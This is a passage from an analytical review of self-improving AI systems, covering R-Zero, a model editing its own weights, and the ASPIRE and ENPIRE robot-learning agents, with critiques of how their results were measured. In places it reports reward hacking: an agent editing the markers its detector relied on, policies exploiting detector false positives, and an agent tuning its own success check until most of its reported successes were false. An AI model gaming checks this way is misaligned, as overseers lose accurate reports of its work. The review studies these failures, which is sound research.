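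Over three rounds, the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose about 7 points from 42.6, and that of the 8B model rose about 5 points from 48.6. (The paper's text and tables give slightly different figures.) Questions from an untrained Challenger produced about a third of the 4B model's gain and two thirds of the 8B model's, so training the Challenger helped less than the total gains suggest, especially for the 8B model.

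The smallest model's scores, at 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round and then fell, while the 4B model's scores peaked after three rounds before falling. The table shows the 4B model's scores, along with those of a version in which a single model played both parts.

| Round | Score, separate models | Correct pseudo-labels | Score, one model | Correct pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
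| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Even after the fall, both versions scored above the untrained model. The pseudo-label accuracy is an estimate, because another AI model supplied the reference answers. A separate check of the first three rounds, with GPT-4o as the judge, gave higher figures, but they also fell, from 79% to 69% to 63%.

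Huang and colleagues doubt that falling label accuracy is the main cause of the decline, because the 0.6B model began to get worse when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%. They suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety and amplify its existing biases. For the single-model version, they suspect overconfidence, since the same model writes each question and supplies its answer.

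Several follow-ups use more outside information. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the Challenger a few human examples and filters questions by difficulty. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses several variants of the Solver and also rewards questions on which they disagree, though variants of one model may well share its mistakes. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to cover tasks without a definite answer. Despite the "zero data" in its title, it relies on predefined pairs of better and worse responses.

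### Producing answers and checking them

Self-training can help when a model is better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one, a difference called the *generation-verification gap*. In Sudoku, for example, checking a completed grid is much easier than filling it in.

One way to measure the gap is to compare the answers a model produces with the ones it accepts. Suppose a share $g$ of its answers is correct, and its check accepts a share $t$ of the correct answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

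$$v = \frac{gt}{gt + (1-g)f},$$

and the gap is $v - g$. If 40% of the answers are correct and the check accepts 90% of those but only 30% of the wrong ones, then 67% of the accepted answers are correct. Training on them gives the model something better than its own average to imitate. If the check accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero and filtering adds nothing. If it prefers wrong answers, as the vote did in the 40–50 example, the gap is negative and training makes the model worse.

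The gap can also close as a model learns to produce the answers that its check would accept, leaving less to gain unless the check improves too. In test-time reinforcement learning, the check does improve, at least for a while. On one competition benchmark, the model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above its original majority-vote accuracy. But the model needs some ability to start with. Across MATH-500's five difficulty levels, the gain shrank from 45 points on the easiest problems to 17 on the hardest.

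Running a program to check answers avoids the model's own errors in judging them. In *Absolute Zero*, Python accepts all correct answers and no wrong ones, so $v$ is 100% whenever the model finds any correct answer. That may be why Absolute Zero's larger models kept improving, whereas R-Zero's declined. However, in their own comparison on the same base models, Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero at its peak scored higher than Absolute Zero on mathematics. Evidently, training on noisy answers in the subject being tested can help more, for a few rounds, than training on perfectly checked answers in another subject.

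### Editing the weights directly

A model may also be able to change its weights without training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B a copy of its weights and asked it to improve them. It could write Python code to read and change them, examine its internal activations, and run the original and edited versions on the same practice problems. Each session allowed 20 runs of the model and 200 runs of its code. The software blocked the calculations that ordinary training uses.

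In the main experiment, the system tested the model's chosen edit once on reserved practice problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it or withdraw. It submitted an edit in three of the first eight sessions. On 490 held-out problems, each answered eight times, the edit from session 2 raised accuracy by 4.0 points, and the edit from session 8 raised it by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%. Both gains were statistically significant.

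The best edit raised a single parameter, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer, a type of layer that keeps a running summary of the text. Fewer answers then ran out of tokens. In one case, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times without giving an answer. As with test-time reinforcement learning, the gain seems to come largely from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics.

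The edit persists and helps on new problems, so it meets the L1 standard. But every session started from the original weights, so the model that entered session 8 was no better at editing than the one that entered session 1. The rising scores are therefore not evidence of recursive self-improvement.

In a second task, the researchers damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise, which reduced its accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, but it also changed 19 healthy matrices, and accuracy recovered only to 33.0%. Changing the faulty matrix alone would have restored accuracy to 55.0%. The model's tests had shown that its repair worked, but not that most of it was harmful.

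Smaller models did badly when editing their own weights. The 2B model made no edit, and only 10% of its code runs worked. The 4B model added random noise, which broke it in every test, and eventually withdrew. The 9B model tested its changes only on problems it already got wrong, so it could not detect a drop in accuracy, and it submitted an edit that took its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but each smaller model had only one session on its own weights.

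The method used labels, because the model received answers to practice problems that had been graded against known correct answers. The smaller models' sessions did not include the final test on reserved problems. That test would almost certainly have exposed the 9B model's edit, but it also needs known answers.

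## ASPIRE: repairing robot programs from records of failed attempts

When a robot's policy is written as code, an agent can repair it like other software. In Code as Policies (2023), a language model wrote Python programs that called ready-made functions for finding objects and moving a robot arm. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stored programs for reuse once GPT-4 judged that they had worked. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voyager discovered 73% fewer items without that check. Eureka wrote reward functions for simulated robots, trained a policy with each one, and used the results to write better reward functions. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) lists ASPIRE among the few systems that combine feedback from running the code, memory across tasks and a search over alternative programs.

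NVIDIA built ASPIRE with four American universities (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The system keeps the base model's weights fixed and changes the robot programs and a skill library, which consists mostly of written advice on avoiding particular failures.

### Repairing one program

A coordinator assigns each task to a coding agent, which writes a Python program using supplied functions for perception, grasp planning and movement. In one simulated household task, the robot has to drive up to a radio and pick it up:

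1. The agent runs its first program. The robot finds the radio but never reaches it.
2. ASPIRE records every perception, planning and control call. Each record holds the inputs, the outputs, the return status and camera images from just before and after the call.
3. The agent reads the records. The perception call had returned a position for the radio, but `navigate_to_pose` had repeatedly returned `PLANNING_ERROR`. The program was sending the robot to points within about 20 cm of a table edge, and the planner rejected them to avoid a collision.
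4. The agent leaves the perception and grasping code alone. It adds a routine that tries to approach the radio from other angles.
5. The agent runs the patched program. The robot reaches a clear side of the table, locates the radio again and picks it up.

If the agent had known only that the task failed, it might have tried to fix perception or the grasp. A record can still be misleading, because a call can fail as a result of an error in an earlier one. If perception had placed the radio in the wrong spot, the error could also have appeared first in the navigation call.

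### Searching for other programs and storing skills

When an agent keeps patching an approach that can't work, ASPIRE can search more widely. The agent writes several new programs, drawing on the three best so far and the records of their failures. It runs them all and repeats this until one reaches a set success rate or the budget runs out.

After a successful repair, ASPIRE stores the general lesson as a skill instead of storing the whole program. The radio skill describes the failure (planning errors near an obstacle), when the advice applies and what to do. A skill can also include a short code example.

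Before ASPIRE stores a skill, a second agent attempts the original task using the proposed text. The coordinator admits the skill only if this agent also succeeds. The check can catch a fix that worked by luck, or one that relied on something missing from the description. But the second agent works on the same task as the first, so its success doesn't show that the skill will help with other tasks.

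### Practice layouts and test layouts

The main benchmark, LIBERO-Pro, alters the simulated tabletop tasks of an older benchmark, LIBERO, for example by moving the objects or changing the goal. A number called a seed fixes each layout, including the positions of the objects and the robot. For each altered task, ASPIRE debugs its program on 15 seeds, uses 15 more to choose between candidate programs, and runs the final program once on another 50.

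The 50 test layouts are therefore new to the program. However, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* that all three sets of seeds come from the same altered version of the task. If the alteration moves a cabinet across the table, ASPIRE also practises with the cabinet there.

Such practice can make a large difference. RAX, a robot agent that Huang and colleagues built, wrote a program for putting a bowl in a cabinet drawer. The program solved all 50 standard layouts but none of the 50 with the cabinet on the other side. After five practice episodes with the moved cabinet, it solved all 50 of those layouts too. ASPIRE's scores show that its programs handle new layouts of a practised task, but not how they would cope with an unexpected change. When the goal changes, some preparation is unavoidable because the program has to pursue the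 new goal.

### Results with Opus 4.6

The table compares ASPIRE with CaP-Agent0, an earlier coding agent that writes a new program for every layout and can retry during the test. ASPIRE ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | CaP-Agent0 | ASPIRE |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Pro, 60 altered tasks | 18% | 72% |
| Handing an object from one arm to the other | 20% | 92% |
| Lifting an object with both arms | 74% | 71% |
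| Fitting a nut onto a peg | 0% | 9% |
| Driving to a radio and picking it up | 56% | 88% |
| Driving to a soda can and picking it up | 72% | 88% |

Programs written by human experts succeeded in 36% of the radio trials. In the two driving tasks, however, ASPIRE kept writing code during the test, one block at a time, so those scores do not measure a finished program.

Lu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. On LIBERO-Pro, an agent that received 15 example programs but never ran its own code scored 14%. Adding the detailed records, repeated debugging and the skill library raised this to 62%, and adding search raised it to 72%.

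The records alone do not account for the rise from 14% to 62%. Li and colleagues note that the comparison does not separate the effect of the records from that of the library. It also compares repeated attempts with a single attempt, a problem Verma found in most published evaluations of self-repair.

Other robot experiments vary the feedback more carefully. Li and colleagues review one in which agents revised programs for four simulated tasks. The final programs succeeded in 15.3% of held-out layouts when the agents received only a basic report of the outcome, compared with 54.2% when they had camera video and joint movements. In a study of simulated flying robots, execution records raised success from 31.7% to 48.3%. In tests of CaP-Agent0, however, raw images made results worse, while written descriptions of what had changed between images helped.

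Another experiment also gives some evidence against the value of diagnosis. A small model that received advice chosen for its type of failure recovered from 85.3% of its initial failures within five tries, compared with 68.3% for resampling. But advice meant for a different type of failure worked just as well, at 86.1%. The model never saw a detailed record, and a stronger model may make better use of one.

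### Uneven repairs

In three independent runs on ten LIBERO-Pro tasks, ASPIRE's average success rates were 62.8%, 67.4% and 59.2%. Success rates on individual tasks varied much more between runs. The program for opening the middle drawer succeeded on every test layout in one run and on none in the other two. ASPIRE writes one program for all 50 layouts of a task, so a single poor choice of strategy can make every attempt fail.

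The acceptance gate also sometimes kept the worse program. After a search, ASPIRE used the 15 validation layouts to choose between the repaired program and the best one from the search. In 13 of 37 cases, the program it kept scored lower on the test layouts than the one it rejected. Some of these differences were small, but in one task ASPIRE kept a program that solved 8% of the test layouts and rejected one that solved 84%. With 15 validation layouts, a mistake that large would almost never happen by chance, so something else was probably wrong with that validation.

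ASPIRE did much better with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, averaging 99% across 80 LIBERO-Pro tasks, including 20 longer ones. Its success at fitting the nut rose from 9% to 100%. Search added little to the average because ordinary debugging left few failures. But Lu and colleagues measured single-attempt programs only with Opus 4.6, so it is unclear how much of the 99% comes from ASPIRE's repairs and how much Opus 5.5 could have achieved on its first attempt.

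### Using old skills on new tasks

To test the library by itself, Lu and colleagues had ASPIRE collect skills from LIBERO-90, a set of 90 mostly short tasks. The agent then wrote one program for each of the 20 longer tasks without practice or repair. With the full library, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 31% of trials, compared with 4% for CaP-Agent0.

| Tasks that contributed to the library | Average success | Success on one stove task |
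|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 0% |
| 25 | 13.7% | 2% |
| 50 | 21.5% | 68% |
| 90 | 30.5% | 26% |

ASPIRE did about as well as CaP-Agent0 when its skill library was empty, so nearly all of its advantage comes from the stored skills. This is good evidence of a lasting gain, which is the L1 standard.

Li and colleagues think the drop on the stove task shows that a growing library can also do harm. Irrelevant advice could well mislead an agent, but the drop could also be chance. Each figure for that task comes from one generated program, and the drawer program scored 100% in one run and 0% in another, though both began with an empty library. The steady rise in the average over 20 tasks is more reliable.

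### Three tasks on a real robot

The next experiment used a real robot with two arms and a different coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5. ASPIRE had learned its skills on a simulated robot with a different arm and different control functions, so the new agent could not run the old code unchanged. It read the relevant skill as advice and debugged its own program on the real robot.

| Task | Tokens without skill | Tokens with skill | Success without skill | Success with skill |
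|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 8.7 million | 5.1 million | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Lift a soda can | 61.9 million | 6.6 million | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open and push a drawer | 334.9 million | 81.7 million | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The token counts cover work up to the first successful program. When the agent attempted the drawer task without a skill, it used up its budget and never produced a successful program.

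Development took fewer resources with the skill on all three tasks, but the results appear to come from one development run per condition, and resource use could vary between runs as much as success did in simulation. The researchers also chose the skill for each task, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could find the right skill in a large library. A skill for lifting cans reduces the resources needed to learn to lift a can on another robot, but this doesn't show that the agent has become better at repairing programs in general, as the L3 standard requires.

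### The Rubik's Cube trial

In a separate trial, GPT-6 Astra used the same kind of robot to solve a Rubik's Cube. A standard solving program supplied the moves, but the agent had to identify the colours from camera images, turn the faces without dropping the cube and keep track of its state. It wrote down what it learned, such as how to support two layers while turning the third.

| Episode | Result | Time | Completed turns | Time per turn |
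|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not solved | 50 min 54 s | 3 | 16 min 58 s |
| 2 | Solved | 39 min | 5 | 7 min 48 s |
| 3 | Solved | 77 min 10 s | 25 | 3 min 5 s |

Lu and colleagues present the falling time per turn as efficiency that increases as skills accumulate. Some of the fall may not come from learning. Every episode includes work that doesn't depend on the number of turns, such as inspecting the cube, and a longer solution spreads the time for that work over more turns. A fixed 29.5 minutes plus 1.9 minutes per turn would give almost exactly the times for episodes 2 and 3 without any learning between them.

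The same formula predicts about 35 minutes for the first episode, which took 51 minutes and ended in failure, so the agent probably learned something early on. All three episodes took place in one session, so the agent could draw on its earlier conversation as well as its written skills. The trial does not separate the effects of the two.

### What resisted repair

One of the hardest tasks was putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. When the objects were moved, ASPIRE using Claude Opus 5 failed on all 50 test layouts, and it failed on all 50 again after more debugging with the complete skill library. Search raised success to 26% with the objects moved and to 42% on the version with a changed goal.

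In a separate run, Opus 5's program picked up the mug by the rim and had to lay it on its side to fit it through the opening. The handle then stuck out and jammed the door. The cause was the grasp chosen several steps earlier, so a better way of pushing the door would probably not have helped. Opus 5.5 grasped the handle and slid the mug in upright. Without search, it solved 96% of the layouts with moved objects and all the layouts with the changed goal.

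Opus 5.5 used the same robot functions as Opus 5, so the functions were not the obstacle. RAX agents, which write their own movement code instead of using ready-made actions, also almost always failed at this task. Their success rate rose only from 0% to 2% after four practice episodes with the objects moved.

Other tasks may need abilities that the supplied functions lack. If no function reports contact force, for example, an agent can't write a program that uses force to detect when a peg has entered a hole. It has to find a clumsy substitute or wait for a person to add the function. RAX gives its agent force readings for this kind of work. But Lu and colleagues argue that keeping the set of functions fixed makes debugging manageable and safer.

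### Skills that go stale

ASPIRE checks a skill once, before storing it. Suppose one skill in the library is to stop 30 cm from a table, a distance that worked when the skill was new. If engineers later fit a wider base, the robot may hit the table, but the skill stays in the library. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that entries can become outdated, redundant or misleading, and say the library needs repeated checks and a way to remove bad entries.

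No one knows how quickly robot skills become outdated. Li and colleagues found no robot study that changed the camera, hardware or control functions and then measured what share of a stored code library still worked. The nearest evidence comes from SEAR, a benchmark in which coding agents practise simulated robot tasks. One set of finished programs scored 94.4% under normal conditions and 66.0% with hidden hardware faults. When the camera moved, the score fell to 9% because the programs did not check where the camera was.

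Revising old entries seems to help. RoboBridge, another system with a library of written procedures, replaces an entry only when a new version does better on validation layouts. It scored 83% and 94% on two parts of LIBERO-Pro, compared with 44% and 57% for a version that could add entries but not revise them. Even with revision, local fixes may still not produce a completed task, as the later case of 123 rounds of self-repair shows.

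### Who supplied the success checks and resets

In simulation, nobody has to label ASPIRE's individual attempts, although people designed the checks for success. The benchmark's code uses the objects' positions to determine whether the task succeeded, and the simulator restores the starting layout. ASPIRE's instructions forbid the agent from reading the simulator's hidden object positions, and the coordinator checks that proposed skills follow the rules.

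The checks can be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) cites a manual audit that found 22 bugs and four design limitations in LIBERO, its variants, and three other robot benchmarks or benchmark families. According to Li and colleagues, one check counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin. Other bugs affected the instructions or starting positions. Correcting one part of LIBERO-Pro raised one method's score from 0.4% to 53.2% and moved it from last place to first. Some of the very low scores for systems that ASPIRE beat may therefore reflect faults in the benchmark, and a lenient check could have raised ASPIRE's own scores.

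A real robot has no such built-in check. In the Rubik's Cube trial, the agent judged its progress from camera images and the robot's measured state. A person wrote the initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene between episodes. Lu and colleagues say that ASPIRE is not yet a fully autonomous learner in the real world, and that becoming one would also require reliable success detection, safe resets, safety monitoring and a way to keep the robot calibrated.

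Letting the agent build its own success check is risky. In one SEAR run, an agent tuned a check for object placement on 16 episodes. The check then reported success in 699 later attempts, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent saved them as facts, and the run's final score was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same setup.

Resets are also a large practical obstacle on physical robots. With Opus 5.5, ASPIRE ran 10,555 simulated attempts to develop programs for 60 tasks, or about 176 per task. If a person needed two minutes to reset a real scene after each attempt, the resets for one task would take nearly six hours. ENPIRE automates resets on its physical robots for this reason.

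## ENPIRE: coding agents improving policies on physical robots

ASPIRE did most of its debugging in a simulator, which checked whether each attempt succeeded and reset the objects. ENPIRE, which NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley released in June 2026, runs the whole loop on real robots. Its agents therefore have to build their own way to check for success and reset the objects before they can improve a policy.

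*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) divides the work into two stages. In the first, coding agents write a success detector, a reset routine and safety limits for one task, with feedback from people. The system then freezes this code. In the second, the agents change training code and policies, test them on the robots and keep what works, with no person judging the attempts.

The main tasks are:

- **Push-T:** slide a T-shaped block into a target position and angle without gripping it.
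- **Pin insertion:** put pins into holes 4 mm across.
- **GPU insertion:** seat a graphics card in a motherboard.
- **Zip-tie cutting:** pick up scissors and cut the tail off a zip tie.

### Building the success detector

People record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts. They set targets for a success detector's response time, its precision (the share of accepted attempts that succeeded) and its recall (the share of successful attempts that it accepts). An agent then writes the detector, runs it on the recordings and revises it.

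The pin detector combines three measurements. A camera image shows whether the pin's tip lines up with the hole, the arm's position shows how deep the pin has gone, and motor torque gives an estimate of the contact force. The depth measurement matters because, as Han and colleagues point out, parts can look aligned when one is not inserted far enough.

For threading a zip tie, the detector relies on two cameras. NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page shows the steps:

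1. An object detector finds the head and the strap of the zip tie in each image.
2. A segmentation model called SAM3 marks the pixels that belong to each part.
3. For each camera, the code checks whether the strap passes through the head by more than a fixed length.
4. The code combines the two verdicts into a reward of 0 or 1.

The second camera is there to prevent false positives. From above, for example, a strap lying under the head could look as if it went through. The agent also tried different text prompts for SAM3, cropped out the background and sped up the code until it responded within 150 milliseconds.

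Segmentation limits how accurate a detector like this can be. In a separate test on 20 simulated kitchen objects, SAM3 found 10 from their original names in low-resolution images and 14 at higher resolution. With prompts the agent had reworded, it found 14 at low resolution and 17 at higher resolution. Two cameras also can't measure how firmly a zip tie holds, but a gentle tug with a force reading could.

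### Resets and safety limits

The reset routine is itself a robot program. For GPU insertion, it finds the card and the slot, grips the card, uses motor torque to confirm the grip is firm, pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position. A further check records whether the reset worked.

Resets usually put the robot at the start of the hardest part of the task. In pin insertion, the reset routine picks up a pin and holds it over the hole, and then the policy takes over. This saves robot time, but the policy's success rate covers only the insertion, not fetching the pin. Han and colleagues warn that resetting only to convenient states can leave out the failures a policy most needs to learn from.

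Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, notes that the need for automatic judging and resetting also limits which tasks such a system can attempt. NVIDIA shows automatic resets for Push-T, pin insertion, GPU insertion and threading a zip tie, but not for cutting a zip tie, which the robot can't undo.

The safety limits restrict where the arms can go and how they can move. If a policy crosses a limit, the attempt counts as a failure and the reset begins. A separate torque limit caps the force of the grip, so the gripper should stall on a bad contact instead of breaking something. These measures mainly protect the equipment, and people nearby need further protection.

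Freezing the code prevents one kind of reward hacking. The DGM's agent 114 raised its score by editing the markers its detector relied on, but ENPIRE's agents can't edit their detector or limits during the second stage. They can still produce a policy that exploits the detector's mistakes.

### Improving the policy

Each agent is instructed to reach a 100% success rate over every window of 50 consecutive attempts. It can read research papers, edit the training code, run policies on its robot and study the videos and logs. It has unrestricted internet access and executes commands without asking for approval at each step.

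The agents choose how to build the policy. They can write it as code, as ASPIRE does, or train a neural network. Training methods include *behaviour cloning*, in which the network learns to imitate recorded demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, with the detector supplying the reward. The agents can also combine code with an existing neural policy. In a simulated kitchen, an agent found that NVIDIA's GR00T policy succeeded more often if a motion planner first moved the gripper to a point above the object. The same approach later worked for picking up the real scissors.

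In one pin-insertion run, a team of agents tried 86 ideas in roughly three hours. The most useful change to the training was a penalty that kept the policy close to the demonstrations during reinforcement learning. It raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Mixing demonstrations into the training data added 3.8 points, and a smaller batch size added 0.9.

A version of this timeline on NVIDIA's page includes a larger step of 12.5 points, labelled "Re-evaluate". If the label means that the agents only retested existing policies, that part of the rise comes from measurement noise, not better policies. The chart also plots the average of the agents' best results, which noise tends to inflate.

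Nobody intervenes during this stage, but the training data can still include human input. The software stores human-controlled movements separately and mixes them into each training batch.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether lessons from one task help with another. After pin insertion, the agents wrote a summary of how their training methods had developed. New agents received this summary for GPU insertion, without the old data or trained policies, and reached a high success rate. The summary is a retained change to how the system learns, which meets the L2 standard. But the experiment would need a matched group of agents without the summary to show that the summary made learning faster, as L3 requires.

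### Why two agents failed on real Push-T

The researchers tried ENPIRE with three different coding agents. Codex ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Code ran on Opus 4.7, and Kimi Code ran on Kimi K2.6. In this experiment, the agents wrote Push-T policies as code, without training a neural network. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. In simulation, Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took about twice as long.

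Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to variation in the physical world. The simulator's physics is consistent, so when the score rises after an edit, the edit is probably the cause. On a real table, friction, the block's movement and the robot's response vary between attempts and between robots. A push that works once may turn the block too far the next time.

The variation also makes it harder to tell which version is better. Suppose one policy succeeds 60% of the time and another 70%, and the agent tests each 20 times. The worse policy will score at least as well as the better one about three times in ten. An agent that keeps whichever scores higher will often keep the wrong one and then build on it.

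This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of friction from other differences, such as errors in locating the block. The researchers responded by encouraging agents to combine written code with trained policies in later tasks and by testing ideas on several robots at once.

ENPIRE also used an easier version of real Push-T to study what information the agents need. Codex first succeeded after 55 minutes when it could look at images directly, 72 minutes when it could access images only through code it wrote itself, and 99 minutes when it had to ask a separate vision model to describe them. In CaP-Agent0's tests, written descriptions had helped and raw images had hurt performance, so the best form of feedback seems to depend on the agent.

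The agent program also affected the results. On the same easier task, Opus 4.7 was slower in Codex than in Claude Code. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 did best in most cases, while Clark writes that it and Claude Code each led at times.

### Eight robots working in parallel

ENPIRE can run on eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, a computer and a coding agent. The agents share code and results through Git, the standard version-control system for software, and copy changes that worked at other stations.

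| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight robots | Total robot time, one robot | Total robot time, eight robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 5 hours | 16 hours |
| Pin insertion | Over 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | Over 1.5 hours | 5.3 hours |

Eight robots reached the same result a little over twice as fast as one, but used about three times as much robot time in total. Robots stand idle while their agents read logs, write code or wait for the language model. In a larger fleet, the agents also spend more time summarising each other's work, and each robot spends a smaller share of its time moving.

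Token use rises as well. If every agent used tokens at the same constant rate, eight agents working for 40 minutes would use about three and a half times as many as one agent working for 90. The actual increase was larger, because the eight-agent fleet used well over eight times as many tokens per minute as a single agent. A larger fleet makes sense when finishing sooner is worth more than the extra computing and hardware. For a laboratory with one robot, the slower run is much cheaper.

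These times appear to cover only the second stage. Building the detector and reset takes extra work once per task, which is easier to justify if many robots or experiments reuse them.

### What the 99% success rate means

The headline result is a 99% success rate on real manipulation tasks, but the policy can make up to eight tries in each attempt. NVIDIA's page labels the figure "pass@8". If every try had the same independent chance $p$ of success, then

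$$1 - (1-p)^8 = 0.99,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.44$. A policy that fails more than half of its individual tries could therefore score 99%.

Xiao and colleagues stress that the tries are not independent, because each one follows an observed failure and starts from the state that failure left. If the policy learns something from a miss, such as how far off it was, its later tries may go better than its first. The first-try rate could then be below 44%. For example, a policy with a 30% chance on the first try and 46% on each later one would still reach about 99%.

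The dependence can also make the first-try rate higher than 44%. A policy that succeeds on the first try from 99% of starting positions and can never succeed from the rest would also score 99%, and its first-try rate would be 99%. So the 44% is a useful reference point, but not an estimate of how often ENPIRE's policies succeed on the first try.

Xiao and colleagues argue that recovery matters for reliable use. This is reasonable for pin insertion, where a robot that misses the hole loses only a few seconds by trying again. But if a failed try bends a connector or cuts the wrong cable, seven more tries don't help. For such tasks, the first-try success rate and the damage per failed try would be more informative.

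### What 50 successes in a row can prove

For pin insertion, the agents had to reach 50 consecutive successes. Meeting this demanding target doesn't show that the policy never fails, because a policy with failure rate $f$ still has a $(1-f)^{50}$ chance of 50 successes in a row if its attempts are independent.

| True failure rate | Chance of 50 successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% | 61% |
| 2% | 36% |
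| 5% | 8% |
| 6% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

If a finished policy succeeds 50 times out of 50 in a single test, its failure rate could still be as high as about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Under ENPIRE's measure, a policy fails only when it runs out of tries, so a perfect record doesn't show how many individual tries went wrong.

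The calculation assumes a single test, whereas ENPIRE's agents keep testing until they reach the target. A policy that fails 6% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing one test of 50 attempts, but a 37% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. If it runs continuously, it will succeed 50 times in a row after about 350 attempts on average. Testing many different policies has a similar effect, since the first to reach the target may have done so by luck rather than because it is the best.

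To remove this bias, the researchers could freeze a policy once it reaches the target, then run a new test of a length fixed in advance. Fifty successes with no failures in that test would support the 6% limit. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take 299 successes with no failures, or about five hours if each attempt and reset took a minute. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take 2,995 successes, or about 50 hours.

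Even then, the result would apply only to the conditions of the test. Fifty attempts on one robot in one afternoon share the same lighting and calibration, and nearly the same wear on the gripper. A new batch of pins or a slightly loose camera could change the failure rate even if the policy stayed the same.

### When the detector accepts a failure

All of these figures depend on the success detector. If it counts a failed attempt as a success, the score is inflated and a streak of successes can continue towards 50. In reinforcement learning, the error also rewards the movements that led to the failure and makes them more likely. If the agent trains the next policy to imitate apparent successes, that policy learns from the failed attempt too. The error can also lead the agent to keep a bad change to the training code.

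Training can turn a rare detector error into a common one. Suppose careful insertion works 60% of the time, and the detector recognises every success. A quick push that leaves the pin jammed just past the depth threshold never works, but the detector accepts it 80% of the time. Training would favour the quick push, so the measured success rate would rise from 60% to 80% while the true rate fell to zero. Freezing the detector would not prevent this, because the policy changes which kinds of failure the detector has to classify.

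False positives also do the most harm early on, when real successes are rare. The table uses the earlier formula for the share of accepted answers that are correct, assuming a detector that accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures.

| True success rate of the policy | Share of accepted attempts that really succeeded |
|---|---|
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 99% |

If half of the human recordings were successes, this detector would have a precision of 95% on them. At the start of training, with a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, half of the detector's rewards would go to failures. Repeated tries make a false reward more likely. If the detector wrongly accepts 1% of failed tries, and its errors are independent, a policy that fails all eight tries has a 7.7% chance of being credited with a success.

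Xiao and colleagues describe the precision and recall targets as part of the design process but report no measured false-positive rate for the finished detectors. For the zip-tie detector, they set aside labelled recordings that the agent could not train on and prevented it from changing how the score was calculated. However, the agent could study the failures and kept revising the detector to meet the targets. Because the recordings guided these revisions, they were not strictly a held-out test, and the detector may look more accurate on them than it would on new recordings.

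A few minutes of recordings also can't show that the detector's error rate is low. If they contained 30 failures and the detector rejected all of them, its actual false-positive rate could still be nearly 10%, by the same reasoning as for the 50 successes. And people made the recordings before the second stage began, so they may not include the kinds of failure that a trained policy produces.

Han and colleagues recommend checking rewards against measurements or labels that the learning system cannot use. For pin insertion, a person could inspect a random sample of the final policy's accepted attempts, or a separate device could pull on each pin with a known force. If 299 sampled attempts all passed, the share of false successes among accepted attempts would be below 1% with 95% confidence for that policy under those conditions.

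## A household robot that ran 123 rounds of self-repair without completing its task

ASPIRE and ENPIRE both raised success rates on the tasks their agents practised. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar loop that ran for several weeks on a simulated household task. Its agents installed 20 external models and produced 57 skill changes that passed every test, but the robot never completed the task.

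### The task and the agents

The robot was a single arm on a mobile base in RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator. It had to move anything on the top shelf of the fridge to another shelf, then take mustard and mayonnaise from the counter and put them on the top shelf. The task takes about fifteen steps, and the condiments start outside the robot's view. Wang later added two easier tasks, moving an object from the counter to a cabinet or to the sink, so that skills would have to work in more than one setting. A fourth task, moving an object from a cabinet to the counter, served only for testing.

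| Part of the system | What it did | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Task program | Called skills in order and declared what each step should achieve | An orchestrating agent |
| Skills | Found objects and places, moved the robot, grasped and released | A proposing agent |
| External models | Supplied image segmentation, grasp planning and motion planning | A research agent, which found, installed and tested them |
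| Routing rules | Chose between several versions of a skill | An automatic fit to the logged results |
| Testing system | Judged steps, accepted or rejected changes, stored past attempts and described the robot's motors | People only |

Under Wang's rule, people could repair the testing system but could never write a skill, a task program or the code that connects an external model. All three agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol for the first 75 rounds and on GPT-6 Astra after that. The robot never called these models. While it worked, it had access only to its camera images, its joint readings and the external models that its skills used.

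### How a change was accepted

In each round the robot attempted its tasks, and an evaluator with access to the simulator's exact state judged every step. The evaluator returned a short diagnosis for each failed step, such as `wrong_region` or `no_grasp_contact`. The proposing agent received these diagnoses, the records of earlier attempts, and camera images from the start and end of each failed step. It could write a code change or, if it thought no code would help, request a new model.

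A code change then went through several tests:

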